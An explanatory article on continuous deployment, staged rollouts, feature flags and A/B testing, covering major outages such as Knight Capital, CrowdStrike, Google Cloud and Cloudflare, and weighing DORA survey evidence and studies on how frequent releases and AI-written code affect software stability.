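# Continuous deployment and online controlled experiments in software organizations: what they improve and which harms they miss

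## What are continuous deployment and online controlled experiments?

Continuous deployment is the practice of releasing every software change to users as soon as it passes a set of automated checks, often many times a day. An online controlled experiment, better known as an A/B test, is a randomized trial on the users of a website or app. Some users get a changed version, others get the unchanged one, and the company compares how the two groups behave. Large internet companies do both, often with the same software, and makers of AI chatbots have also adopted them.

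The older way of shipping software was to collect changes for months and release them together. Continuous deployment reduces the batch size, or the amount of change in one release, to a single change or a handful. Survey researchers study whether this improves results, chiefly at DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a program Google has owned since 2018. DORA measures throughput, meaning how fast changes reach users, and instability, meaning how often those changes fail or need rework.

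### From commit to release

A feature flag is a switch in the code that a team can turn on or off for chosen users without a new release. For example, a developer at a hypothetical online shop thinks the checkout button would sound less pushy if it read "Continue" instead of "Buy now". She adds the new label to the code, keeps the old one, and puts both behind a feature flag. Users with the flag on see "Continue", and everyone else still sees "Buy now".

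She then commits the change, which adds it to the company's shared copy of the code. A colleague usually reads it over, and a server runs the automated tests, small programs that check, for example, that the page still loads and the button still places an order. At IMVU, an online chat company and an early adopter, the tests took only nine minutes spread over 30 to 40 machines, and copying the new code to the servers took another six, according to the company's own description in DevelopSense (2009), a blog on software testing. IMVU had no manual quality check between those two steps.

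Deploying code puts it on the live servers, while releasing it makes it available to users. Jez Humble, on the website Continuous Delivery (2010), defined continuous deployment as "the practice of releasing every good build to users". He distinguished it from continuous delivery, in which the software is always ready to release but the business decides when to release it. Feature flags blur this distinction, because code can reach the servers within minutes while the feature stays off. In *The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment* (2017), their report on a meeting of ten software companies, Parnin, Helms and colleagues write that Instagram often ran new features this way for up to six months without showing them to users.

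When the shop does want people to see "Continue", it starts with very few of them and widens the group while the measurements stay good. This is a staged rollout. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe the system they built at Uber and give a sample schedule, which would look like this for the button:

| Day | "Continue" | "Buy now", for comparison | "Buy now", outside the comparison |
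|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The two groups stay the same size through day four, because combining data from days with different proportions can distort the result. The system tracks measures such as the share of sessions in which the app crashes, a login succeeds or a customer places an order. If the "Continue" group does worse by more than chance would explain, the developers get an alert, and either the developers or the system turns the flag off for everybody. This return to the earlier version is called a rollback, and with a flag it needs no new code.

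A change that has passed its tests still needs monitoring because some faults appear only under live traffic and with live data, as KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*. As an example of the damage a faulty update can do, they cite the July 2024 update from the security firm CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. At Meta, a change typically runs first on servers that receive a copy of real traffic, then on a small number of live machines or in a small region, then more widely. At each step the system checks crashes, errors, and processor and memory use, where possible against machines that have not yet received the change. This comparison works better than a fixed limit because traffic varies by hour and day of the week and would trip a fixed limit even when nothing was wrong. When a check fails, most of Meta's pipelines roll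 back automatically.

False alarms were the main ongoing problem, because engineers stop investigating alerts that are usually wrong. A year's work on the checks cut Meta's false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Time is a harder limit, because some faults build up over hours and a rollout cannot wait indefinitely with other changes queued behind it.

### The same change as an experiment

If the rollout went smoothly, the shop would know that "Continue" does no obvious damage, but not whether it is better than the old label. To find that out, it needs an A/B test, ideally before the new label reaches everyone.

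The first step is to split users at random into a treatment group, which gets "Continue", and a control group, which keeps "Buy now". In practice, a program assigns each user to a group by feeding their ID into a hash function. This is a calculation whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022), in *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe what a large company needs from this step. It must be fast, because hundreds of thousands of requests arrive per second. It must assign a returning user to the same group. A user's group in one experiment must also not affect their group in another, or the effects of the two experiments would mix.

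Random assignment lets the shop attribute any difference in behavior to the label. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the subject, show how a comparison without it can mislead. Microsoft Office 365 subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay. Random assignment splits heavy users about equally between the two groups.

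Suppose each group has 500,000 people, and 25,000 (5%) place an order in the control group, compared with 25,750 (5.15%) in the treatment group. The treatment effect is the difference that the change causes. The shop would estimate it here at 0.15 percentage points, or 3% more orders. This is an average, so the change could have a large effect on a few people or opposite effects on different people. A statistical test estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap this large.

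Besides orders, the shop could compute many other metrics, including measures of engagement (how much people use the product) and retention (whether they come back to it). Before the test begins, the team should choose an overall evaluation criterion, the single measure it will use to judge whether the change succeeded. Kohavi, Tang and Xu want this criterion to be measurable during the test and believed to drive the company's long-term goals. They reject profit because raising prices can increase it this month but reduce it later. When the outcome that matters takes too long to observe, companies predict it from a short-term measure called a surrogate.

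The team also names guardrail metrics, which the change must not worsen even if it improves the main measure. The textbook compares this to a cruise ship, where better food would never justify making passengers less safe. The shop could use crashes and page-loading time. If orders rise and the guardrail metrics don't worsen, the team will probably release "Continue" to everyone. Otherwise, it drops the label or tries another wording. When deciding, managers also weigh costs and benefits that the metrics leave out.

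### One switch for both

Feature flags can support both deployment and experiments. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, tells a story about a team working on a simulation game. The developers use a flag to hide unfinished code, then to show a new algorithm to a random 1% of players in case it breaks. The product manager realizes she could use the same system to resolve a long argument over whether a different feature makes the game more playable. She would only need a larger group of players and a control group.

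Limiting damage and measuring effects are different purposes, and confusing them wastes time. At LinkedIn, which ran over 5,000 experiments a year, a typical test went through four stages of about six days each. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, found that staff waited almost as long with 5% of users on the new version as with 50%, often hoping for a clear result. Because the small stages exist to limit damage, they advised moving through them as soon as the risk looks low and then spending at least a week at 50%, where an even split gives the most precise comparison. The company can then release the change to everyone or keep a holdout, a group of perhaps 5% of users who go without the change for a month or more, to measure long-run effects.

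Khan Academy, the education nonprofit, combines continuous deployment with online experiments for its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes how one product, GrowthBook, manages both the feature flags and enrollment in experiments. Most of these experiments assign conversations rather than students to a version, so a student may get version A in one chat and version B in the next. This yields many more independent data points, but it is a poor way to detect effects that build up in a student over several conversations, because the same student may have used both versions.

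### Origins and scale

The logic of the A/B test comes from farming experiments. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher developed the practice of randomly assigning treatments to plots of land while working at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. In a later note on his 1926 paper *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher wrote that experimenters had confused making a trial more precise with obtaining a valid estimate of its error. The method reached the web around the turn of the century. According to an article in The Conversation, Google's engineers ran their first A/B test in 2000 to find out how many search results to put on a page.

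Continuous deployment was first presented to the public in June 2009, when Eric Ries reported in Startup Lessons Learned's *Why Continuous Deployment?* (2009) that his former company, IMVU, had deployed new code fifty times a day on average. The same month, two engineers from the photo-sharing site Flickr gave an influential talk, *10 deploys per day*. Allspaw and Hammond (2009) acknowledged that change causes most outages but argued for making small, frequent changes with good tools. Hammond (2009), in *Dev and Ops Cooperation at Velocity 2009*, described the aim as making many changes to the site "without breaking it too often". Allspaw and Hammond's slides already list "bucket testing", an older name for A/B tests, as one use of a feature flag.

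Growth since then has been steep but uneven. The ten companies that Parnin and colleagues studied ranged from 1,000 deployments a day to one or two a year. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reports that Microsoft's search engine Bing had more than 200 tests running on any given day. With that many tests, nobody can check every version of the site before release, since even twenty simultaneous two-way tests allow 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, combinations. Bing therefore relied on alerts from the live site instead of heavy testing beforehand.

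The best current figures come from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Microsoft puts its total at about 100,000, or some 270 a day, and Meta says it runs hundreds of thousands. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Social media companies can finish in under a week, while travel sites have to wait longer for people to book. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, but an earlier survey of 13 organizations found that most experiments ended within two weeks.

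### Working as built and doing good

In the shop example, the "Continue" button displays correctly, causes no crashes and brings in 750 extra orders. The automated tests and the rollout support the claim that the change works as built, and the experiment supports the claim that it raises orders. But "Continue" is a vaguer label than "Buy now", and some of those 750 people may have pressed it expecting another page where they could review their basket. The order count would include any accidental purchases. A guardrail on returned goods might expose the problem, but only if someone thought to include it and the parcels came back before the test ended.

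A team can measure its metric correctly and still have picked the wrong metric, and measuring more carefully will not fix that choice. Kohavi, Tang and Xu borrow Ries's term for the general problem, "achieved failure", which means faithfully executing a plan that was wrong from the start.

Bing faced this problem when it chose its criterion. Its long-term goals were a larger share of all search queries and more advertising revenue. Kohavi and Thomke (2017) note in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* that worse search results would advance both goals for a while, because people who cannot find what they want search again and click on more ads, until they eventually switch to another search engine. Bing's executives and analysts therefore decided to aim for fewer queries per task and more tasks per user. A test that counted queries and ad clicks would have favored the worse search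 engine, even if it had been just as well randomized and just as precise.

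## Why might smaller, more frequent releases cause less trouble?

Advocates of continuous deployment argue that very small releases cause less trouble, even when there are more of them, because each one is easy to diagnose and undo. A simple calculation shows how far this argument holds.

### Ten changes, together or one at a time

Suppose the online shop has finished ten changes, and each has a 2% chance of containing a fault that disrupts the site. Ten such changes contain an average of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 faults. If faults occur independently, the chance that all ten changes are sound is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%.

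| | One release of ten changes | Ten releases of one change |
|---|---|---|
| Expected faults in total | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a given release fails | 18% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one failed release | 18% | 18% |
| New changes to suspect after a failure | 10 | 1 |
| Sound changes lost in a rollback | about 9 | 0 |

Splitting a large release into smaller ones makes faults easier to deal with, though it does not remove any, because they are already in the code. If orders stop coming in after a release that combines ten changes, any of the ten could be the cause. So could any of the 45 possible pairs, since two changes that work separately can clash. After a release with a single change, the developers can start by checking that change.

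Ten changes form 45 pairs that could clash, even when the changes are released one at a time, because each new change could clash with any that are already live. But with single releases, a new clash always involves the newest change, so withdrawing that change ends the problem. Rolling back a combined release of all ten would also end the problem, but it would take about nine good changes away from users.

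In *DORA metrics*, an article for the deployment-software company Octopus Deploy, Yates says that as Facebook's releases grew larger, they failed more often and more badly, and the causes became very hard to find. Releasing far more often let the company ship more changes with fewer major failures, according to Yates, who gives no figures.

Batch size could also affect the 2% chance of a fault. DORA's *Working in small batches* notes that large changes are hard to review and test, especially when an AI tool has written them, so reviewers may catch more faults in small ones. But a team that releases dozens of times a day has little time for manual checks, and IMVU did without them. If dropping those checks raised the chance of a fault from 2% to 4%, the shop would have twice as many faults to recover from. The calculation doesn't show which effect is larger, and researchers have mostly surveyed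 software teams to find out.

### A failure rate that falls automatically

The shop cut its failure rate from 18% to 2% by splitting its release, without writing better code. The change fail rate, a common measure of quality, works the same way. DORA defines it as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) lists it among the program's four original measures. A team that moves to smaller batches will see this rate fall even if its users run into as many faults as before.

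Yates compares two imaginary companies. Company A deploys four times a year and half its deployments fail, each taking two days to fix. Company B deploys 3,650 times a year with a 1% failure rate and fixes each failure in an hour. Company B has about 36 failures a year and Company A has two, but Company B is down for about 36 hours and Company A for 96. Yates concludes that B is probably the more reliable service and that worrying about the total number of failures is a distraction.

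That conclusion depends on the recovery times. If Company B took more than two hours and forty minutes to fix each failure, it would have more downtime than Company A. Company B's low failure rate is also weak evidence that its developers are careful. Suppose both companies made the same 3,650 changes, with about 912 in each of Company A's four releases. A release that large would fail half the time if each change had a 0.08% chance of being faulty. Company B's changes, with a 1% chance, would be about thirteen times as likely to contain a fault.

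### The cost of a release and the cost of waiting

Releasing every change separately makes sense only if each release takes little work. According to DORA, one reason teams used to release in big batches was that handing work from developers to testers, and then to the staff who ran the servers, took a lot of effort however small the change.

In *A Taxonomy of Software Delivery Performance Profiles*, Forsgren, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020) describe the trade-off between large and small releases with a model that Ford W. Harris published in 1913 for factories deciding how many parts to make at once. The transaction cost is the cost of completing and deploying a batch. The holding cost is what the company loses while finished work waits, such as sales from a feature that customers cannot use yet. Releasing in smaller batches lowers the holding cost but raises the total transaction cost,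 because it requires more deployments.

In Harris's model, releasing *n* changes at a time costs a team roughly *KD/n + hn/2* a week, where *D* is the number of changes it finishes each week, *K* is the cost of a release, and *h* is the weekly cost of each waiting change. The total is lowest when *n* = √(2*KD/h*). Suppose a team finishes ten changes a week, each release takes $2,000 of staff time, and each waiting change costs $100 a week. Its best batch size is twenty changes, or one release every two weeks. If automation cuts the cost of a release to $20, the best batch size falls to two changes, or five releases a week.

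Automating first matters. If the shop moved to five releases a week before automating anything, it would spend about $10,000 a week on releases, while releasing every two weeks would cost about $2,000 a week in total, including the cost of waiting. The formula also leaves out the cost of faults, which are harder to trace in a large batch, so the best batch size is probably somewhat smaller than the formula suggests.

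The model is hard to test. Shape of Code's *Evolution of the DORA metrics* (2022), a critical blog post, points out that DORA measured neither of the two costs. DORA also didn't measure batch size, which Forsgren and colleagues consider hard to do objectively. They used release frequency instead, reasoning that more frequent releases must be smaller. But a team that finishes one change a month and releases it immediately has a low release frequency and the smallest possible batch. The post adds that releasing much less often than Google does makes business sense for some companies.

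### Three conditions

Small releases limit damage only if each change reaches only some users or machines at first, the team detects faults quickly enough that the latest change is still the likely cause, and undoing a change also undoes its effects. Some releases cannot meet the last condition. For example, a company that publishes an AI model for download cannot recall the copies.

The effects of the first two conditions multiply. A fault that affects 1% of users for 10 minutes causes a thousandth of the disruption of one that affects all users for 100 minutes.

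Reports on five large outages show how these conditions fail in practice, but we can't estimate from them how often this happens, because companies rarely publish a report when a staged rollout catches a fault early.

### When a rollback makes things worse

In July 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, installed new code on its order-routing system in stages, a few servers at a time. According to a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the flag that had once turned the old code on.

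Knight installed the new code in stages, but this could not reveal the mistake because the code was for a stock exchange program that did not begin until August 1. That morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran the old code, which no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

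Knight did not detect the problem before the market opened, even though an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails with an error message naming the old code. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight then tried to stop the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. But orders were still arriving with the reused flag, so those servers began running the old code too. Even a perfect rollback would only have stopped new trades, without undoing the ones Knight had already made.

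Only one of Knight's eight servers was faulty at first, but it could send an unlimited number of orders. Knight had no automatic control to stop trading once the firm had too much money at risk. Such a control would have limited the damage better than having only one faulty server did.

### Configuration that skips the rollout

In the other four outages, the companies already released their software in stages. Changes to data or configuration, meaning the settings and lists that software reads while it runs, triggered these outages. The companies sent those changes out through a faster process that reached every machine almost at once.

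CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 was very small. The company tested new versions of its security software on its own staff and then on early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the rules the software used to detect suspicious behavior were not released in stages like these. On July 19 the company sent out two new rules, and one crashed Windows.

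The rule checked 21 values, but the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist. The mismatch had been there since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests and rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software had never had to read it. The company's validation program missed the problem because it was also written for 21 values. CrowdStrike had trusted the new rules partly because four earlier ones had worked, but none of those had required the software to read the 21st value.

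CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the millions already crashing and restarting in a loop. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported that the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows machines running the software to be back online. The release had not been limited to a small share of machines first, and CrowdStrike's remedies included releasing the rules in stages.

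Google Cloud's detection worked very well during its outage on June 12, 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full report. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added code to the system that checks customers' requests against their limits. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part didn't run during the rollout because it needed a kind of policy entry that didn't exist yet. When someone later added such an entry with some fields accidentally left blank, Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and the system crashed in every region.

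Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes, they had applied a prebuilt off switch everywhere. But in one of the largest regions, so many servers restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on, and recovery took up to two hours and forty minutes. The last affected product, a service for running AI models, recovered more than seven hours after the outage began, according to Google's status updates in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

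The staged release had put the new code in a few regions at a time, but had not run it on the data that would crash it. Google wrote that a feature flag would have caught the crash before customers saw it.

Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects many websites, had a similar outage on November 18, 2025. Every few minutes, it sends all its machines a new file for detecting bots. A change to database permissions added duplicate entries to this file, which pushed it over the software's size limit. The software then failed instead of ignoring the file.

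An automated test detected the problem within minutes, but engineers took almost three hours to find the cause and stop the file. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the company was introducing the permissions change gradually, so the file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence. The gradual rollout, which normally makes a fault easier to trace, made this one harder to trace because each bad file still went to every machine.

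Less than three weeks later, on December 5, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a defense against a newly discovered security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and sites accounting for 28% of the company's web traffic stopped working (Cloudflare, 2025). Alerts came within three minutes, and engineers reversed the change and ended the outage after about 25 minutes, but the update had reached every server before the alerts came.

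The bug was in the code that processed the off switch. Cloudflare had often used such switches to stop incidents, but never on this type of rule. Turning something off also changes a live system, so it can fail like any other change.

### How much speed is worth

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike had reason to use the fast route, because attackers move quickly and delaying a finished defense carries a high risk. But Cloudflare's December outage came from switching off an internal tool, which could have waited. In its prevention plan, Cloudflare (2026) called the speed of its configuration system a feature but concluded that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. It also found that its own security controls had slowed both repairs by keeping engineers out of the tools they needed.

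By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most internal configuration changes gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. If a machine receives a file it cannot read, it should keep using the previous one. The company says this work would have prevented both outages, which is plausible given their causes, though only another bad file would test the claim. Cloudflare still releases frequently, and it deployed one of its systems more than 50 times in one week that spring. Changes to that system go first to customers on the free plan, so they are the most likely to encounter a new fault.

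## How strong is the evidence that frequent releases improve results?

There is fairly good evidence that a company can release software very often without lowering its quality. The evidence that releasing more often improves results is much weaker. Most of it comes from DORA's surveys, in which software professionals describe their own teams. A few researchers have studied companies' records instead. AI-written code now provides another test, because it has sharply increased the number of changes some companies make.

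### How the surveys work

DORA and its predecessors ran a survey every year from 2014 to 2025, except in 2020. Nearly 5,000 people answered the survey for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) between June 13 and July 21 of that year. DORA recruited many of them through blog posts, e-mails, social media and word of mouth in its community. It also used survey panels to reach groups and industries that these channels tend to miss. The sample is not random, and people who follow DORA's work or are proud of how their team releases software are probably more likely to respond.

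Respondents choose from ranges to estimate how often their organization deploys, how long a committed change takes to reach users, what share of changes cause a problem that needs fixing, and how long recovery takes. In 2025, 16% said they deployed several times a day, while 24% said they deployed less than once a month. The ranges are broad. The most common answer for the failure rate was "8%-16%", so a team that cut its rate from 15% to 9% would have given the same answer both times.

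DORA's researchers then analyze the answers in three ways. Factor analysis finds questions whose answers rise and fall together, which suggests that the questions measure the same underlying thing. Cluster analysis sorts respondents into groups with similar answers. The algorithm doesn't rate the answers as good or bad, so the researchers name the groups afterwards. For many years they used labels such as "low", "high" and "elite". For structural equation modeling, the researchers draw a diagram of what they think causes what, estimate the strength of each proposed effect, and check whether the diagram fits the correlations in the data.

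### The central claim

The most influential account of the surveys is a book, *Accelerate* (2018), in which Forsgren, Humble and Kim drew on four years of data, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organizations. They compared the high performers in the 2017 survey with the low performers and found that the high performers:

- deployed 46 times as often
- got a change from commit to deployment 440 times as fast
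- recovered from downtime 170 times as fast
- had one-fifth the change failure rate.

High performers were also about twice as likely to exceed their goals for profitability, market share and productivity. Forsgren, Humble and Kim concluded that speed and stability rise together and that both predict how well the whole organization performs.

Taken at face value, these ratios mean that high performers had about nine times as many failed deployments (46 ÷ 5) but spent about 95% less time in total recovering from them. The ratios are imprecise because respondents answered in broad ranges. Their size is also partly due to cluster analysis, which looks for groups that differ on these measures and so will find one that deploys much more often than another. The result is informative mainly because the analysis could have found that a larger share of the fast teams' deployments failed, and in 2017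 it did not.

### Is fast recovery speed or stability?

Whether speed and stability are correlated depends on how stability is defined, and DORA has changed its definition. In the first survey, in 2014, the change failure rate did not correlate significantly with the other three measures, according to Harvey, who leads DORA. The researchers left it out of that year's definition of performance. From 2015 they counted it, along with recovery time, as a measure of stability.

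RedMonk's *DORA Report 2024* (2024), a commentary by industry analysts, reports DORA's admission that the failure rate has long been an outlier among its four measures. In 2024, DORA moved recovery time to the throughput measures and paired the failure rate with a new measure, the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that were unplanned bug fixes.

This change weakens the older claim that speed and stability support each other. For years, DORA supported that claim partly with the finding that teams that deploy often also recover quickly. Under the new grouping, this finding is a correlation between two measures of speed, which is unsurprising because a team that can deploy a feature in minutes can also deploy a repair in minutes. The remaining evidence is the link between throughput and the two measures of instability. Both are shares of all deployments, so splitting the same work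 into smaller releases can lower them without reducing the number of failures.

The groups have also shifted from year to year. RedMonk recounts that the medium performers of 2016 had a worse failure rate than the low performers, no elite group emerged in 2022, and the medium group of 2024 had a lower failure rate than the high group. Harvey explained that speed and stability still correlated within each group, even though the comparison between groups showed the opposite.

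In 2025 DORA replaced the performance levels with seven profiles, based on eight measures that include burnout and friction at work. The two best profiles cover about 40% of respondents and combine high throughput with low instability. DORA takes this as strong evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth". The result shows that a team can have both. But another 15% of respondents belong to stable teams that do valuable work at a slower pace, so frequent releases are evidently not the only way to get good results. DORA also presents one group as a warning against "speed without stability", but describes that group as having low throughput.

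### Association and cause

Even a consistent correlation would not show that frequent releases cause better results. Suppose 100 teams work on modern software and 100 work on old software. Changes fail 10% of the time in modern software and 30% of the time in old software, however often a team deploys. Modern software is easier to deploy, so 80 of the teams working on it deploy daily, compared with 20 of the teams working on old software. The average failure rate would be 14% among the teams that deploy daily and 26% among the rest. Someone who saw only those averages could conclude that daily deployment nearly halves the failure rate, even though it has no effect in this example.

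Researchers can correct for this by comparing teams whose software is of similar age, but only if they asked about its age. Derek DeBellis, DORA's lead researcher, told DX, a newsletter on developer productivity, that the team tries to list such factors before the survey begins because it cannot adjust for anything it did not measure. DORA also diagrams its causal assumptions so that others can dispute them, which most industry surveys do not do.

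Some important factors, such as engineers' skill, are hard to measure with a questionnaire. The arrows in the diagram could also point the other way. A profitable company can afford better automation, and a team whose system rarely breaks will feel safer deploying often. Diagrams with reversed arrows can often fit the same correlations equally well. The survey, which DORA itself calls "a snapshot, not a video", is poorly suited to showing which came first.

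Another problem is that the same person reports both the practice and the result. Shape of Code describes asking hundreds of people for software data and finding that most had none, and suggests that many of the answers may be guesses. Random errors in those guesses would usually hide a real relationship. But someone who likes their job may overrate the team's speed, its reliability and the company's success, which would create a correlation among all three.

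Software developers can misjudge their own work. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in an experiment that the AI evaluation group METR ran between February and June 2025. The developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. How often a team deploys is much easier to know than how long a task would have taken without AI, so DORA's basic measures are probably more accurate than those developers' estimates, but ratings of product quality or organizational success may not be.

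Outsiders also have trouble checking the results. In 2022, Shape of Code's author had seen neither the data nor the questions. Coelho (2026) records in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* that DORA has since made its 2024 and 2025 questions public. The 2025 report also gives the distribution of answers and sample code for the analysis, but the code runs on invented data. Testing the conclusions would require the individual responses, which DORA has not published.

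*A review of Accelerate*, by a practicing software engineer, calls the book's claim of scientific validation questionable but most of its broad recommendations fine. This seems right, because advice can be good even when the study behind it cannot prove that it works. The reviewer also advises companies to ask when deploying more often would stop being worth the effort. They cannot learn that from a comparison of high and low performers.

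### The case for surveys

Forsgren, Humble and Kim anticipated many of these objections. They argue in *Accelerate* that automatic records are often incomplete, and that only employees can see some things, such as a company's culture. Collecting comparable records from thousands of organizations would also be nearly impossible. They point out that a few false answers hardly matter in a large sample, and that many people would have to lie in the same direction to distort the result. This answers the charge of lying well, but shared optimism can bias many honest answers in the same direction.

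DeBellis told DX that the team starts with about 700 possible questions, tests them for clarity and length, and screens out people who seem not to have answered in good faith. He clusters the data in four ways and has more confidence in a result if at least three of them agree. The team also sets aside effects that are too small to matter in practice, even when they are statistically significant. With 3,000 respondents, for example, a difference of just a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale could pass a significance test.

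These steps make it less likely that DORA's patterns are artifacts of wording or method. They help less in identifying what caused the patterns. Following the same organization as its release schedule changes is more useful for that.

### What company records show

In *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (2016), Savor, Douglas and colleagues studied the social network and a currency-trading company. Developers' productivity did not fall while the engineering team grew about 20-fold and the code about 50-fold. The number of critical problems caused by deployments stayed almost constant, however many deployments there were. This count is better evidence than a falling failure rate, because smaller releases can lower the rate by themselves.

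Still, neither company had a comparison group that released slowly over the same period. Both were also improving their tools and hiring people, which could have offset any harm from faster releases. Several of the researchers had worked at the two companies, and a firm where continuous deployment had gone badly would have been less likely to publish its results.

Facebook's mobile apps provide a more direct test. Over four years, the company went from releasing its Android app every eight weeks to releasing it every week. *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook* (Rossi, Shibley and colleagues, 2016) found that release frequency did not directly affect productivity or quality. The paper suggests that a faster schedule forces a company to automate its release process, which saves developers work. If so, some of the benefits that companies attribute to frequent releases come from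 automation.

Mozilla made a similar change in 2011, when it began releasing a new version of its Firefox browser every six weeks instead of roughly once a year or less often. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compares versions from before and after the change by their crash rates, how long the browser typically ran before crashing, and the share of bugs reported after a release. Users did not encounter significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the new versions crashed sooner after a user started them.

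Users did not necessarily get fixes sooner when developers fixed bugs faster. *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle on the Integration Delay of Addressed Issues* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) examined 72,114 Firefox issue reports. Once a developer had dealt with an issue, the change took a median of 50 days longer to appear in a release under the rapid schedule than under the old one. The researchers found that the project had prioritized clearing the backlog under the slower schedule, but favored issues from the current cycle under the rapid one.

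Firefox's six-week release cycle is much longer than the minutes that continuous deployment aims for, so it provides little evidence about releasing many times a day. Its records do show that a faster release schedule does not necessarily mean faster delivery to users. The Facebook and Firefox studies agree more on quality. In both, more frequent releases mostly did not harm quality, but did not clearly improve it either.

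### AI-written code as a test

AI coding tools can increase the number of changes a team makes without improving its tests, its reviews or its ability to undo a mistake. If speed alone improved stability, these tools should have improved both.

In its 2024 survey, the first to study AI in detail, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. In the 2025 survey, when 90% of respondents used AI at work, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

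| DORA survey | AI adoption and throughput | AI adoption and stability |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | lower | lower |
| 2025 | higher | lower |

All the effects DORA estimated in 2025 were modest, at around a fifth of a standard deviation or less, and the link with instability appears stronger than that with throughput. Harvey told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because companies are always under pressure to go faster.

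These findings have the same weaknesses as DORA's others, plus a problem with how DORA measures AI adoption. The measure combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how much they trust its output. People whose tools work well will trust them more, which could make AI look more beneficial than it is. This bias would not easily explain the rise in instability, but people who trust AI's code may check it less, so the extra failures could come from that trust rather than from the amount of AI-written code.

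DORA found no sign that AI adoption softened the harm that instability does to other outcomes. Teams with more instability reported worse product performance and more burnout, whether or not they used AI heavily. This tested a version of one defense of the trade-off, which is that a team that ships quickly can also repair quickly, so users hardly notice the extra failures.

This counts against the idea that speed and stability automatically support each other, but not necessarily against small releases. AI makes it easy to write a lot of code at once, and DORA's researchers suspected in 2024 that changes were getting larger. If so, the theory of small batches would predict more failures. Alternatively, changes could be as small as before but more likely to contain faults. The survey would need to measure the size of changes to distinguish between these explanations.

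DORA recommends small batches for teams that use AI. According to Sev's (2026) summary of the 2025 report, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, AI users in teams that work in small batches had less friction and better product performance. Neither benefit directly measures failures.

In May 2026, DORA published another report, on the financial return from AI coding tools. It describes productivity dipping over the first one to three months and then rising, according to the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *DOP 365* (2026). The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) attributes these stability figures to the same report: incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) rose 242%, monthly incidents rose nearly 60%, and the change failure rate in DORA's model rose from 5% to 6%.

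These figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents rose 60% while incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of pull requests must have fallen by about half. Yet the blog post also links AI to more coding tasks per team and shorter cycle times. The figures probably come from different groups of companies or use different definitions. All three suggest more failures, but they are too inconsistent to show how many more.

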